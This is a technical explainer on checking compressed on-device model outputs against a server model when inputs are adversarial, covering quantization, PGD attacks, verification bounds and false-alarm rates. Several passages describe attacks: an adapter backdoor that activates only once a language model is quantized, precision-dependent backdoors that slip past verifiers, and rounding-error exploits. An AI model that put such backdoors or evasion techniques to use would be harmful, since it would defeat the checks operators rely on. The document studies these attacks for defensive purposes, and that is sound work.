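# Checking an on-device model's outputs against a server model when inputs are adversarial

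## The two models, the attacker and the ways to check

On-device inference means running a trained machine-learning model on the phone, camera or sensor that collects the data, instead of sending the data to a data centre. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 61 studies of attacks and defences, lists the usual reasons for doing this: answers come back faster, less traffic crosses the network, and private data stays with its owner. Privacy matters most in fields like healthcare and finance, where regulation often limits what data may leave the device.

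The device usually runs a compressed copy of the model that the developers trained. We call this copy the device model. The server model, which is the full-precision original or sometimes a larger model, stays on a server. It is usually a little more accurate and is harder for attackers to obtain, so the obvious check is to run the same input through both models and see whether the answers match.

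Whether the check works on an input built to cause an error depends on what it is meant to establish: that the answer is right, that the two models agree, or that the device ran the intended model. The two models can agree on a wrong answer, and the device can run the intended model and still give a wrong answer because the attacker's input fooled that model.

### Why the device runs a copy

Memory is the first constraint. Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues (2026) calculate in *OneComp* that a language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 35 GB at 4 bits. Neither version would fit on a phone, but the same reduction takes a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 3.5 GB, which decides whether it fits. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) add two more limits in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*. The computation needed for attention, the operation that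 relates each word to the others, grows with roughly the square of the text's length, and generating each word uses computation and battery power.

The most common remedy is quantization, which stores each number in the model with fewer bits. The standard version lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of values and moves every weight *w* to the nearest grid point:

$$q = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right) + z,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(q - z)$$

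The scale *s* is the spacing of the grid. The zero-point *z* is an integer that shifts the grid so that zero falls exactly on a grid point. The clamp limits the result to integers that the available bits can represent. The device stores the small integer *q* and in effect computes with the approximation *ŵ*.

For example, suppose the weights 0.70, −0.34 and 0.16 are each stored in 4 bits. In the symmetric form that developers often use for weights, *z* is 0 and the integers run from −7 to 7, so *s* = 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The weights are stored as 7, −3 and 2, and the device converts them back to 0.70, −0.30 and 0.20. Each result is within half a grid step (0.05) of the original, as it would be for any weight inside the range. A finer grid with *s* = 0.05 would bring the two smaller weights within 0.01 of their true values, but the largest would be clipped to 7 and come back as 0.35, half its true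 value. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between rounding error and clipping error, which whoever compresses the model has to balance.

Suppose a neuron multiplies three inputs by these weights and adds up the results. For the inputs 1, 1 and 1, the original weights give 0.52 and the weights rounded to the coarser grid give 0.60. For the inputs 1, −1 and 1, both give exactly 1.20 because the two rounding errors cancel. The difference between the copy and the original therefore depends on the input, and an attacker who can choose the input can search for one where the errors add up.

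Pruning, another method, sets to zero the weights that contribute little, which leaves a sparse model that takes less space and runs faster. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of the large "teacher" model. An engineer can compare a quantized copy with the original layer by layer because the two have the same layout. This may not be possible with a student, whose layout can differ from its teacher's.

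In practice, one server model has many adapted copies. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani et al., 2022) cites an estimate by Facebook that its models ran on more than 2,000 distinct chip designs, for which an operator may need thousands of versions of each model. Compression does not explain every difference between device and server. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou et al., 2021) collects deployment faults from industry, some of them very simple. For example, one image model expects pixel values from −1 to 1. If the app supplies values from 0 to 1, the picture comes out washed out and accuracy drops, but no error message appears. Any scheme that treats disagreement as a sign of attack can mistake bugs like this for attacks.

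### Inputs built to cause errors

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong answer. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls such an input an "adversarial example" and the attack "evasion". The changed input stays similar to the original, often so similar that a person doesn't notice the change.

The standard way to make one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it at the centre of the field, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It repeats one update:

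$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The loss *L* measures how badly a model with parameters *θ* does on the current input *xᵗ* when the right answer is *y*. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, while the attack keeps them fixed and changes the input to increase it. For each pixel, the gradient (∇) indicates whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction. Each pixel's value then changes by a small step *α* in that direction. The projection Π keeps the result within the set of allowed changes 𝒮 around the original *x*, which might, for instance, limit the change in each pixel to a small amount ε.

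Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it kept ending at nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They did not prove it, and they acknowledge that isolated inputs with higher loss might exist.

PGD is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. Without them, an attacker can query the model and learn from its answers, usually with fewer than a thousand queries according to NIST, or build the attack on a stand-in model and hope that it carries over. White-box attacks are much more realistic against an on-device model than against a cloud service. As Hao and colleagues point out, the device model is on any phone or camera that the attacker can buy, while the server model may be somewhere more secure.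 Attacks can also carry over between models, and a quantized copy is very similar to the original, so an ordinary PGD attack on the device model often fools the server model as well. This makes such attacks harder to detect by comparing the two models' outputs.

Text is less convenient for the attacker because a word cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel can, so attacks on text swap words or append odd suffixes. Real attackers do not always use gradients. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, which used cropping, masking and blurring.

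### Who the attacker is

Much of the literature assumes an attacker who controls only the input. The attacker might put stickers on a road sign, upload a doctored photo or send a carefully worded message. In this setting, the phone and server work as designed, and both models are the ones their developers released.

A different attacker tampers with the model only before anyone installs it. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies one version of this attack, in which a malicious provider publishes an adapter, a small file of extra weights that customizes a trusted language model. The adapter works properly while the base model is at full precision but changes selected decisions once the owner quantizes the base model. The attacker has no access to the deployed system and cannot alter users' inputs. Ordinary requests of a type chosen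 in advance, such as questions about a controlled substance, trigger the changed behaviour.

An attacker may also control the device itself. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) considers malware that takes over the software on a small sensor device and reports forged results. This attacker doesn't need a clever input. The malware can upload a clean picture with the correct label while the device acts on something else, and a server that compares only what it receives will not detect the forgery. NIST leaves attacks on the platform itself to ordinary cybersecurity. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that research on adversarial inputs mostly assumes the device has not been compromised.

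Tsiatsikas and colleagues put six of the 17 attack studies in their review under adversarial attacks, but none of the 44 defence studies. This gap is striking, even though their search picked up only papers that mention on-device inference or a close synonym. It would therefore miss general-purpose defences such as adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in a model's training data.

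### What can happen to one input

For a task with one right answer, such as naming the object in a picture, a pair of models can produce five outcomes.

| Device model | Server model | Comparing the two answers gives |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | agreement |
| wrong | right | disagreement |
| right | wrong | disagreement |
| wrong | wrong, same answer | agreement |
| wrong | wrong, different answer | disagreement |

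Disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong. It does not identify which. The server is the better bet, but only on average: when Hao and colleagues ran a standard image classifier, ResNet50, next to its 8-bit copy, the copy alone was wrong on 1,510 test images and the original alone on 925. A rule that always sided with the server would have replaced 925 right answers with wrong ones. And where both models are wrong in different ways, siding with the server swaps one error for another. (With free text the table needs more care, because two differently worded answers can both be right.)

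Engineers call failures of this kind silent, but the word can mean more than one thing. In one case, the device model is wrong and the server model would have been right, but nobody compares their answers. Hao and colleagues observe that operators with thousands of device models typically validate and debug with the original model alone. If they run a suspicious input through the server model and get the right answer, they conclude that nothing happened. In principle this is easy to fix, since the operator only has to keep the device's answer and look at it.

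In the other case, a shared error, both models give the same wrong answer. Comparison cannot detect this error because the outputs match. Detecting it requires information from outside the pair: a known label, a person, another sensor, or a model that does not fail in the same way.

Which attacks are stealthy depends on how the operator checks the outputs. An operator who replays an input on the server will miss an attack built to fool only the device model, but a direct comparison of the two models' outputs would detect it at once. Replay tends to catch plain PGD, while direct comparison tends to miss it. Hao and colleagues treat plain PGD as the easier attack to detect because it makes the server model fail too, and a validator can see that failure. This assumes that the validator knows the right answer. An automatic comparison has no right answer to check against, so it reports agreement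 when both models give the same wrong output.

### Six ways to check

In **live comparison**, the device uploads the input and its own answer, and the server runs its model on the same input. This shows directly whether the two models agree, but it shows whether the device's answer is correct only to the extent that the server model is right. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) tested an early, related method that filtered out inputs on which a full-precision classifier and four quantized ones disagreed, though 37% of the attacks that fooled one model fooled the other four too. Live comparison has nearly the same drawbacks as having no device model, since every input crosses the network and the server does the full computation each time. If the device waits for the server's result, the user also waits for at least one network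 round trip. *Speculation at a Distance* (Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati, 2026) cites mobile-network studies that put a round trip at about 25 milliseconds on 4G and between 37 and 150 on 5G. If the device does not wait, it may act on a wrong answer before the server flags it. Privacy suffers most. *TinyMLOps* (2022) points out that the privacy argument for on-device inference no longer holds once the device regularly shares its data with the cloud.

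**Server-only replay.** The device logs inputs and uploads them later, perhaps over Wi-Fi at night, and the operator runs them through the server model alone. The user notices no delay. Each uploaded input uses as much bandwidth and exposes as much private data as it would in live comparison. The operator learns only the server model's output, which doesn't establish any of the three things they wanted to know about the device. With a human reviewer or a known label, replay can show that the server model fails on an input, and the operator may then suspect that the device failed too. Adding the device's answer to the log turns replay into a delayed comparison. Qiu and colleagues built a tool that also records the output of each layer on the device, so that an engineer can find where the two computations diverge. This adds up to 3 milliseconds per camera frame. They designed the tool for debugging,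 and it relies on logs that haven't been falsified.

**Escalation.** The device answers by itself unless a rule sends the input to the server. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives the simplest rule in one line:

$$\text{send } x \text{ to the server if } \max_{y}\, p(y \mid x) < \tau$$

The device sends the server any input for which the model's highest probability for an answer falls below a threshold *τ*. Some systems instead use the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the first and second choice. The method is appealing because only doubtful inputs require a round trip, which uses bandwidth and gives up some privacy. The server's answer replaces the device's for those inputs, and the rest go unchecked. An attacker who can push the device model into a *confident* mistake therefore keeps the input from reaching the server. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* notes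 that the simple rule has no formal guarantee of reliability. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) provides a statistical guarantee on the average share of device answers that meet the server's standard of reliability. Guarantees of this type need calibration data that resembles future inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't resemble it.

**Token-by-token checking** applies to language models, which write in tokens, or pieces of words. The device model proposes a handful of tokens, and the server model scores them all in one pass. The server keeps the ones it accepts and corrects the first one it rejects. Engineers call this speculative decoding and use it mainly for speed. The server needs the prompt and all the text so far, so the conversation isn't private from the operator. The amount of other data sent depends on the protocol.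 Bare token numbers take a few bytes each, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AsymSpec*, calculate that sending the full list of probabilities over the vocabulary would take roughly 1 MiB for only four tokens. They avoid this by sending each token with its single probability. Every block of tokens requires a round trip, and in one setup that Yang and colleagues measured, communication and waiting made up more than 85% of the total time. Lyu and colleagues calculate that, with a server that needs 50 milliseconds per token and accepts 85% of proposals, this method is faster than the server working alone only if the round trip stays under 108 milliseconds. With a server that needs 20 milliseconds per token, the limit drops to 13 milliseconds. As a check, the method is unusually strict on agreement, since in its exact form the finished text follows the server model's own distribution,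 but it doesn't correct the server model's errors.

**Audit before release.** Developers test the compressed model before it ships, so the check sends no user data and adds no delay later, but they have to do the work. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) observes that inspecting *N* quantized builds takes *N* times the work of inspecting one model, and that most inspection tools are built for full-precision models, so people inspect only the original. The malicious adapter exploits this habit. Li and colleagues propose a paired audit, which runs the same adapter on the full-precision base and on the quantized base intended for deployment, and compares both with known correct answers. Developers repeat it whenever the configuration changes. *CLAID* (2023) describes a version that runs on the phone itself, in which a server sends test data with known answers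 when the model first arrives. An audit can measure both correctness and agreement, which no run-time comparison does, but only for the inputs in the test set, which will not include the attacker's.

**Execution check.** An execution check establishes only whether the device ran the agreed model. Remote attestation certifies which software is on the device, and proof of execution also certifies that the software ran and produced the output. In the scheme that Kiri and colleagues build on, the verifier sends a fresh challenge, and a protected part of the chip monitors the run and aborts it if anything interferes. The chip then signs a token that ties together the challenge, the code and the output. The verifier receives the result and the proof but never the raw input, which preserves privacy. Kiri and colleagues' prototype added 0.83 milliseconds to each run on a small development board.

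Cryptography can do a similar job without trusted hardware, but full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The paper offers a method that needs less computation, in which the machine commits to a record of the whole computation and then opens a few randomly chosen entries. That method is for a client checking a cloud server, the reverse of the case here. The server could also repeat the device's computation and compare the numbers, but this requires the raw input and results that match to the last bit. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that none of the software pipelines it measured gave bit-identical results, and recommends integer-only arithmetic as the natural basis for exact checks.

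An execution check is the only one of the six aimed specifically at an attacker who controls the device. It does nothing against a sticker on a road sign, because the camera did capture that image, the device ran the agreed model on it, and the proof is valid.

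## What can be proved about when the two models agree

A valid execution check does not show whether the server model would have given the same answer to the captured image. For a classifier, the operator can settle this with a few lines of algebra if they know the most that any score can differ between the two models.

### The margin condition

A classifier computes one score for each possible answer and picks the highest. Write *sᵢ* for the server's score for answer *i* and *tᵢ* for the device's, and suppose that no score differs by more than *d*. Let *a* be the server's choice. On the device, the score for *a* is at least *sₐ* − *d*, and the score for any rival *i* is at most *sᵢ* + *d*, so

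$$t_a - t_i \;\ge\; (s_a - d) - (s_i + d) \;=\; (s_a - s_i) - 2d$$

If the server picks *a* by a margin of more than 2*d*, the device also picks *a*, because compression can at most lower the score of *a* by *d* and raise a rival's by *d*.

If the server scores two answers 3.0 and 2.2, the margin is 0.8. Each device score can differ from the server's by at most *d*. With *d* = 0.3, the device scores the first answer at least 2.7 and the second at most 2.5, so the models must agree. With *d* = 0.5, the device's scores could be 2.5 and 2.7, which reverses the order, or both could rise by 0.5, which preserves it. So when the margin is not greater than 2*d*, the models may still agree, but agreement is not guaranteed.

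By the same algebra, the server must agree if the device's margin exceeds 2*d*, so a phone with a proved bound *d* could establish agreement without uploading anything. A proved bound would also help detect tampering, because if the two sets of scores for one input differ by more than *d*, the device did not correctly run the agreed model on that input.

All of this requires *d* to be the worst case over every input the attacker can submit. Developers can easily measure the average difference on clean test images, but that average can be far smaller than *d*. Suppose a neuron has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of the 28 × 28 digit images common in this field. Each input is +1 or −1, and rounding has shifted every weight up or down by 0.04. With random signs, the errors mostly cancel, and the neuron is typically off by about √784 × 0.04 ≈ 1.1. An attacker who matches each sign to the direction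 of the rounding error makes the errors add up to 784 × 0.04 ≈ 31. Even the largest difference among a million clean images is only a lower bound on *d*.

### A ceiling on what comparison can catch

Suppose an attack makes the device wrong on 1,000 images, and on 400 of them the server gives the same wrong answer. A server that compares answers can flag at most the other 600. In general,

$$\text{share of device errors caught} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{\text{shared errors}}{\text{device errors}}$$

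Live comparison of every input reaches this ceiling. A system that uploads only some inputs usually falls below it.

Wherever the margin exceeds 2*d*, the two models agree, so any error the device makes there is one the server makes too. A smaller *d* makes the device a more faithful copy of the server, including its errors. Proving agreement on a set of inputs therefore makes live comparison redundant on those inputs, but it doesn't make the answers more likely to be right.

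### Bounding the difference layer by layer

On a toy network, *d* can be found by trying every possible input. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives an example with two inputs, each of which can stay the same or move one step up or down. The largest difference among the nine resulting cases is 0.067. But if each of 784 pixels can move by up to three grey levels either way, there are up to 7⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 663 digits. Verifiers therefore compute with ranges of values instead of single inputs.

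Computing the range of each network's output and subtracting one range from the other can greatly overestimate how much the networks disagree. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) show this in *ReluDiff* with two one-line "networks", 2.1*x* and 2*x*, for *x* between −1 and 1. Their outputs lie in [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], so subtracting the ranges gives a difference anywhere in [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1*x*, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1]. The estimate is too wide because it ignores that both networks receive the same *x*. Verifiers built for single networks have this problem even when they analyse both networks together. Paulsen and colleagues gave two such verifiers a pair of identical networks, and neither could prove that the outputs matched, with one timing out after several hours.

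ReluDiff and QEBVerif instead carry the difference itself through the network. Let *x* and *w* be a value and a weight in the full-precision network, and *x̂* and *ŵ* their quantized counterparts. Then

$$\hat{w}\hat{x} - wx \;=\; \hat{w}(\hat{x} - x) + (\hat{w} - w)\,x$$

The term *ŵ*(*x̂* − *x*) passes on the difference from earlier layers, and (*ŵ* − *w*)*x* adds the error from rounding this weight. QEBVerif sums both terms over all the neuron's inputs and adds the difference between the two biases (the constants added at each neuron). It then allows half a grid step in either direction, because a fully quantized network also rounds its intermediate results.

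In one neuron of Zhang and colleagues' toy network, 4-bit storage changes the weights 1.2 and −0.2 to 1.25 and −0.25. For inputs that may range over 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6, the difference between the two models' values at this neuron lies between −0.194 and 0.133. The lower bound is the sum of −0.059 from the inherited difference, −0.010 from the weight errors and −0.125 from rounding. Rounding the neuron's result accounts for about three quarters of the interval's width, and a method that considers only the weights would miss this contribution.

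The next step is the activation function, which in these studies is ReLU. It replaces negative values with zero, and the quantized version also caps large values at the top of its grid. The difference passes through unchanged if both neurons are certainly positive and below the cap, and becomes zero if both are certainly negative. If the range includes both possibilities, the verifier has to allow for every case, so its interval becomes wider than the true range of differences. This excess grows from layer to layer. ReluDiff reduces it by splitting the input region in two and repeating the analysis on each half, where fewer neurons are undecided.

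Both groups tested digit classifiers, letting every pixel change by up to three of 255 grey levels. Paulsen and colleagues only reduced the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point, a much smaller reduction than phones usually need. Zhang and colleagues quantized weights and intermediate values to integers. The QEBVerif columns give the results of its more precise propagation method, without a solver.

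| Hidden layers × neurons | ReluDiff, 16-bit floats | QEBVerif, 8-bit | QEBVerif, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 100 of 100, 0.3 s each | 86 of 150, 5 s each | 1 of 150, 5 s each |
| 2 × 512 | 100 of 100, 0.8 s each | 128 of 150, 21 s each | 35 of 150, 22 s each |
| 4 × 1024 | 22 of 100, 1,416 s each | 27 of 150, 274 s each | 1 of 150, 310 s each |

Depth seems to limit QEBVerif more than size does. It proves more about the network with two layers of 512 neurons than about the one with three layers of 100, even though the first has nearly seven times as many parameters. The largest network has about 4 million parameters, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter language model.

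The QEBVerif counts also look better than they are for the purpose of guaranteeing agreement. A task counts as proved if the difference stays below a chosen limit, and the limits ran from 1 to 8. A limit of 8 guarantees agreement only if the margin exceeds 16, while the scores of Paulsen and colleagues' digit networks typically lay between −10 and 10. The widths of the intervals are more telling. At 8 bits they averaged 2.4 for the 2 × 512 network and 6.2 for the 4 × 1024 network, and the server's margin has to be at least that large before the condition can hold. Zhang and colleagues also report only the score of the predicted class, whereas the margin condition needs a bound for every class. (Their propagation could supply the others, so this is a limit of the tests more than of the method.)

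### Solvers and newer bounds

When propagation cannot prove a limit, the limit may be false or the interval may just be too loose. QEBVerif then writes both networks and the allowed inputs as linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and a solver searches for an input on which the difference reaches the limit. Finding one disproves the limit, and showing that none exists proves it. On the aircraft and digit networks that Zhang and colleagues included in this test, propagation alone proved the limit in 60% of the tasks. With the solver added, QEBVerif settled 89%, taking up to an hour per task. Zhang and colleagues left out the 4 × 1024 network to save time and computing resources.

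Solvers can also verify a quantized network by itself. Zhang and colleagues credit Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner with the first such method for networks with more than one bit per number. The method translates the network into a formula about strings of bits, which can match the device's integer arithmetic exactly. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes one version of the translation, which multiplies each weight by a power of two, drops the remaining decimals, writes each layer as integer sums followed by a clamp, and gives every variable enough bits to prevent overflow. The product of two 8-bit numbers needs 16 bits, and adding up 784 such products needs about 10 more. To check robustness, the formula also requires that the input lie in the allowed region and that the answer change. If no assignment of bits satisfies the formula, no input in that region changes the answer.

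The number of bits strongly affects the solver's running time. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, cite an earlier finding that removing the lowest bit of every variable halves this time on average. They use interval analysis to find each variable's range and allocate only the bits it needs. This helps, but *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) notes that the underlying problem, deciding whether a bit-vector formula has a solution, is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time.

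Recent work computes the bounds faster, but not for larger networks. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, represent the possible values as zonotopes. A zonotope is a central point plus a weighted sum of unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. Two values that depend on the same unknown stay linked, so some errors can cancel, which plain intervals do not allow. Debbas and colleagues treat rounding and clamping as one step, which introduces one new unknown per neuron instead of two. Their more precise version adds linear constraints and took 0.38 seconds on average, against 0.56 for QEBVerif's propagation.

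Debbas and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. At the smallest perturbation, about 0.012 on the networks' input scale, its intervals were 1.4 wide on average, against 8.5 for QEBVerif. At about 0.05, QEBVerif's intervals were narrower, averaging 74 against 112. Paulsen and colleagues give the range of ACAS Xu scores as −0.5 to 0.5, so no margin between two scores can exceed 1. An interval of average width is therefore too wide to guarantee agreement on any input, even at the smallest perturbation, though some individual networks and bit widths do better. Debbas and colleagues suggest that the plain version of their method, which takes about 2 milliseconds, could suit large models, but they have not tried it on one.

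### Certifying the device model by itself

Randomized smoothing works on larger networks because it doesn't need to follow values through the layers. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the original one, so the share of copies that get each answer can change only by a limited amount. When more than half the copies get the same answer, the result is therefore certain to stay the same within some distance *R* of the image.

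Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, adapt the method to chips that compute only with integers. Ordinary Gaussian noise needs floating-point numbers, and rounding it would spoil the proof, so they draw from a *discrete* Gaussian distribution, which takes values only on the grid. Their procedure has two stages: 100 noisy runs to find the leading answer, then 100,000 fresh runs to estimate its share of the votes. From these it computes a cautious lower estimate *p* of that share and returns

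$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where *σ* is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the noise's cumulative distribution, which the device looks up in a table. For *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.32, measured as straight-line distance across all pixel values at once. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image allows about 1.5 grey levels per value. The attacker can also spend it all on a few pixels.

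Lin and colleagues certified 8-bit integer versions of ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-20, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per image. The integer version took 55.8 seconds per small image on a desktop processor, compared with 194.4 seconds for the floating-point version. On an iPhone 11, the floating-point version took more than eight minutes. At the four- to fivefold speed-up they report, the integer version would take well over a minute, which is far too slow for a camera feed.

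Such a certificate is useful even without the original image. If the received image has a certified radius *R* and the attacker moved it by less than *R*, the smoothed device model would have given the same answer to the original. That answer can still be wrong, and the certificate does not cover the server model. To certify agreement, an operator could smooth and certify both models around the same image. If their answers match there, they match everywhere within the smaller of the two radii, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. This method avoids *d*, but it requires 100,000 runs of each model and covers only the smoothed models.

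### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers model a network as if it computed with real numbers. The program that runs uses floating-point numbers and rounds after every operation, so a property proved for the real-number model can fail to hold for the program.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding error to attack a verifier that is supposed to give exact answers. They darkened an image until the verifier only just declared it safe. They then used the verifier to find the allowed change that brought the margin closest to zero, and added tiny random changes until rounding error changed the classification. They tested the attack on 32 digit images and 32 colour images, using five ways of computing the same convolution in the PyTorch software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input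 that broke the verifier's guarantee. The fastest convolution method, which also has the largest rounding error, accounted for 32 of the 82.

In every successful case, the margin before the final random changes was at most about 0.0003. Jia and Rinard argue against fixing this by requiring a slightly larger margin than the proof does, because nobody has proved how large the error can get, and because an attacker who supplies the network can rescale its scores until a tiny error looks large. The second reason matters much less when the operator trained the network, and the bounds on *d* described above are far wider than these errors anyway. Even so, the result is no longer proved if the extra margin is chosen by rule of thumb.

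An attacker who does supply the network can make a device and a server that use different arithmetic disagree, even if the model has passed verification. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks containing a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. They used this neuron to switch on a backdoor, and the same network scored 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed this backdoor and another that depends on the order of additions, which can vary between machines and even between runs. The second backdoor never fired in the eight environments they tried, but a sound verifier should still have found it.

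Szász and colleagues note that interval bounds hold for the running program if it always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, and Jia and Rinard suggest quantized computation. Integer sums are the same in any order as long as nothing overflows, so a fully quantized device model is easier to verify than the server model, which usually runs in floating point. QEBVerif treats the server model as a real-valued function, so its bound on *d* does not include the server's rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is part of continuing work on certificates that account for floating-point execution.

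### When a proof is worth having

Running both models shows whether they agree on an input that has already reached the server, so a proof matters only for inputs that never leave the phone. It has to cover pictures that nobody has seen in advance. The published bounds on *d* cover only small changes around a few inputs that the researchers chose. A sticker on a road sign changes some pixels by far more than three grey levels, so the bounds don't cover it.

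A phone could in principle compute a new bound around each picture it takes, but it would need the server model's weights, which would defeat the purpose of keeping that model somewhere safer. The computation would also take time, since the 2 × 512 network required 21 seconds per task on a 96-core machine.

None of these studies bounds the difference for a language model. The margin condition would apply to each token separately, with one score per vocabulary entry. After the first disagreement, the two models would continue different texts, so a bound that assumes identical inputs would no longer apply.

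Where verifiers can only give a loose upper limit on *d*, attacks give a lower limit, because a single input on which the two models' scores differ by *g* proves that *d* is at least *g*. For the 4 × 1024 digit network at 8 bits, the average interval of 6.2 could be close to the truth or many times too wide, and there is no way to tell which from the interval alone. For several ordinary image classifiers, attackers have already found inputs with large score gaps, which rules out a small *d* for those models.

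## Experiments on ordinary disagreement and on attacks that fool both models

Compression changes some answers even when nobody has tampered with the input. Hao and colleagues compared three image classifiers with their 8-bit copies on about 30,000 photographs. Each copy kept at least 96% of its original's accuracy, but on 6.3% to 8.1% of the photographs one model was right and the other was wrong. This count leaves out photographs that the two models got wrong in different ways, so the full rate of disagreement is probably higher. ResNet50 and its copy, for example, were both wrong on about a quarter of the images.

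### How often ordinary answers change

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, counted every changed answer, right or wrong. They converted eight networks with TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, the tools that Google and Apple provide for putting models on phones. These are the rates for some of their 8-bit copies on ordinary test data:

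| Task and network | Inputs | TensorFlow Lite | Core ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Small photographs of objects, ResNet20 | 10,000 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Wildlife photographs, ResNet-50 | 8,154 | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Wildlife photographs, DenseNet-121 | 8,154 | 34.7% | 25.0% |
| Film reviews (positive or negative), LSTM | 5,000 | not tested | 0.12% |

The DenseNet copies were broken. They lost 19 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, which any audit before release would reveal. The wildlife ResNet-50 is more instructive because its TensorFlow Lite copy matched the original's accuracy to two decimal places even though 326 answers had changed, as newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

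These rates also tend to rise when the data is altered or unfamiliar. Hu and colleagues found more disagreements on such data than on the ordinary test set in 241 of 294 comparisons. When they added artificial fog to the digit images, the number of disagreements for one small network rose from 14 to 542 in 10,000. An operator who measures the normal rate on clean test images will therefore tend to underestimate it, and could mistake the effect of fog for an attack. Retraining the original model on the inputs that caused disagreements did not help, because it created new disagreements on other inputs.

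Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same pattern in quantized language models, where individual answers flipped between right and wrong while benchmark accuracy barely changed. Disagreement is more common in free text, because a model chooses hundreds of tokens per reply. If the device model chose a different token from the server model only 1% of the time, two 200-token replies would match exactly in about 13% of cases (0.99²⁰⁰), so a mismatch between whole replies is almost no evidence of an attack.

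### Eighty false alarms for each true one

Suppose that 8% of ordinary inputs cause a disagreement, that one input in 1,000 is an attack, and that every attack makes the two models disagree. Among 1,000 inputs there will be one true alarm and about 80 false ones, so only 1.2% of the alarms point to an attack. This is the best case, a detector that never misses. In general,

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{(1-a)\,f}{a\,t}$$

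where *a* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *f* is the share of ordinary inputs that cause a disagreement, and *t* is the share of attacks that do. If half the attacks fool both models in the same way, *t* is 0.5 and the ratio doubles to 160. If attacks are ten times rarer, it rises tenfold.

A closer copy gives fewer false alarms per attack. The 8-bit Core ML copy of ResNet20 would give about 18. A 16-bit copy of the same network, which changed only 7 answers in 10,000, would give fewer than one, but it is also likely to share nearly all of the original's errors.

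Some of the 80 alarms are still useful to an operator who only wants better answers, because when the two models disagreed in Hao and colleagues' data, the server was right more often. But each alarm is weak evidence of an attack, and somebody has to look through about 80 harmless images to find one that matters.

### Thresholds on confidence

One remedy is to ignore disagreements in which the models were unsure. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary disagreements usually have a small margin, measured in probabilities. They trained simple classifiers to separate disagreements from agreements using the margin alone. In 23 of 30 cases, the classifier would rank a random disagreement as more doubtful than a random agreement more than 90% of the time.

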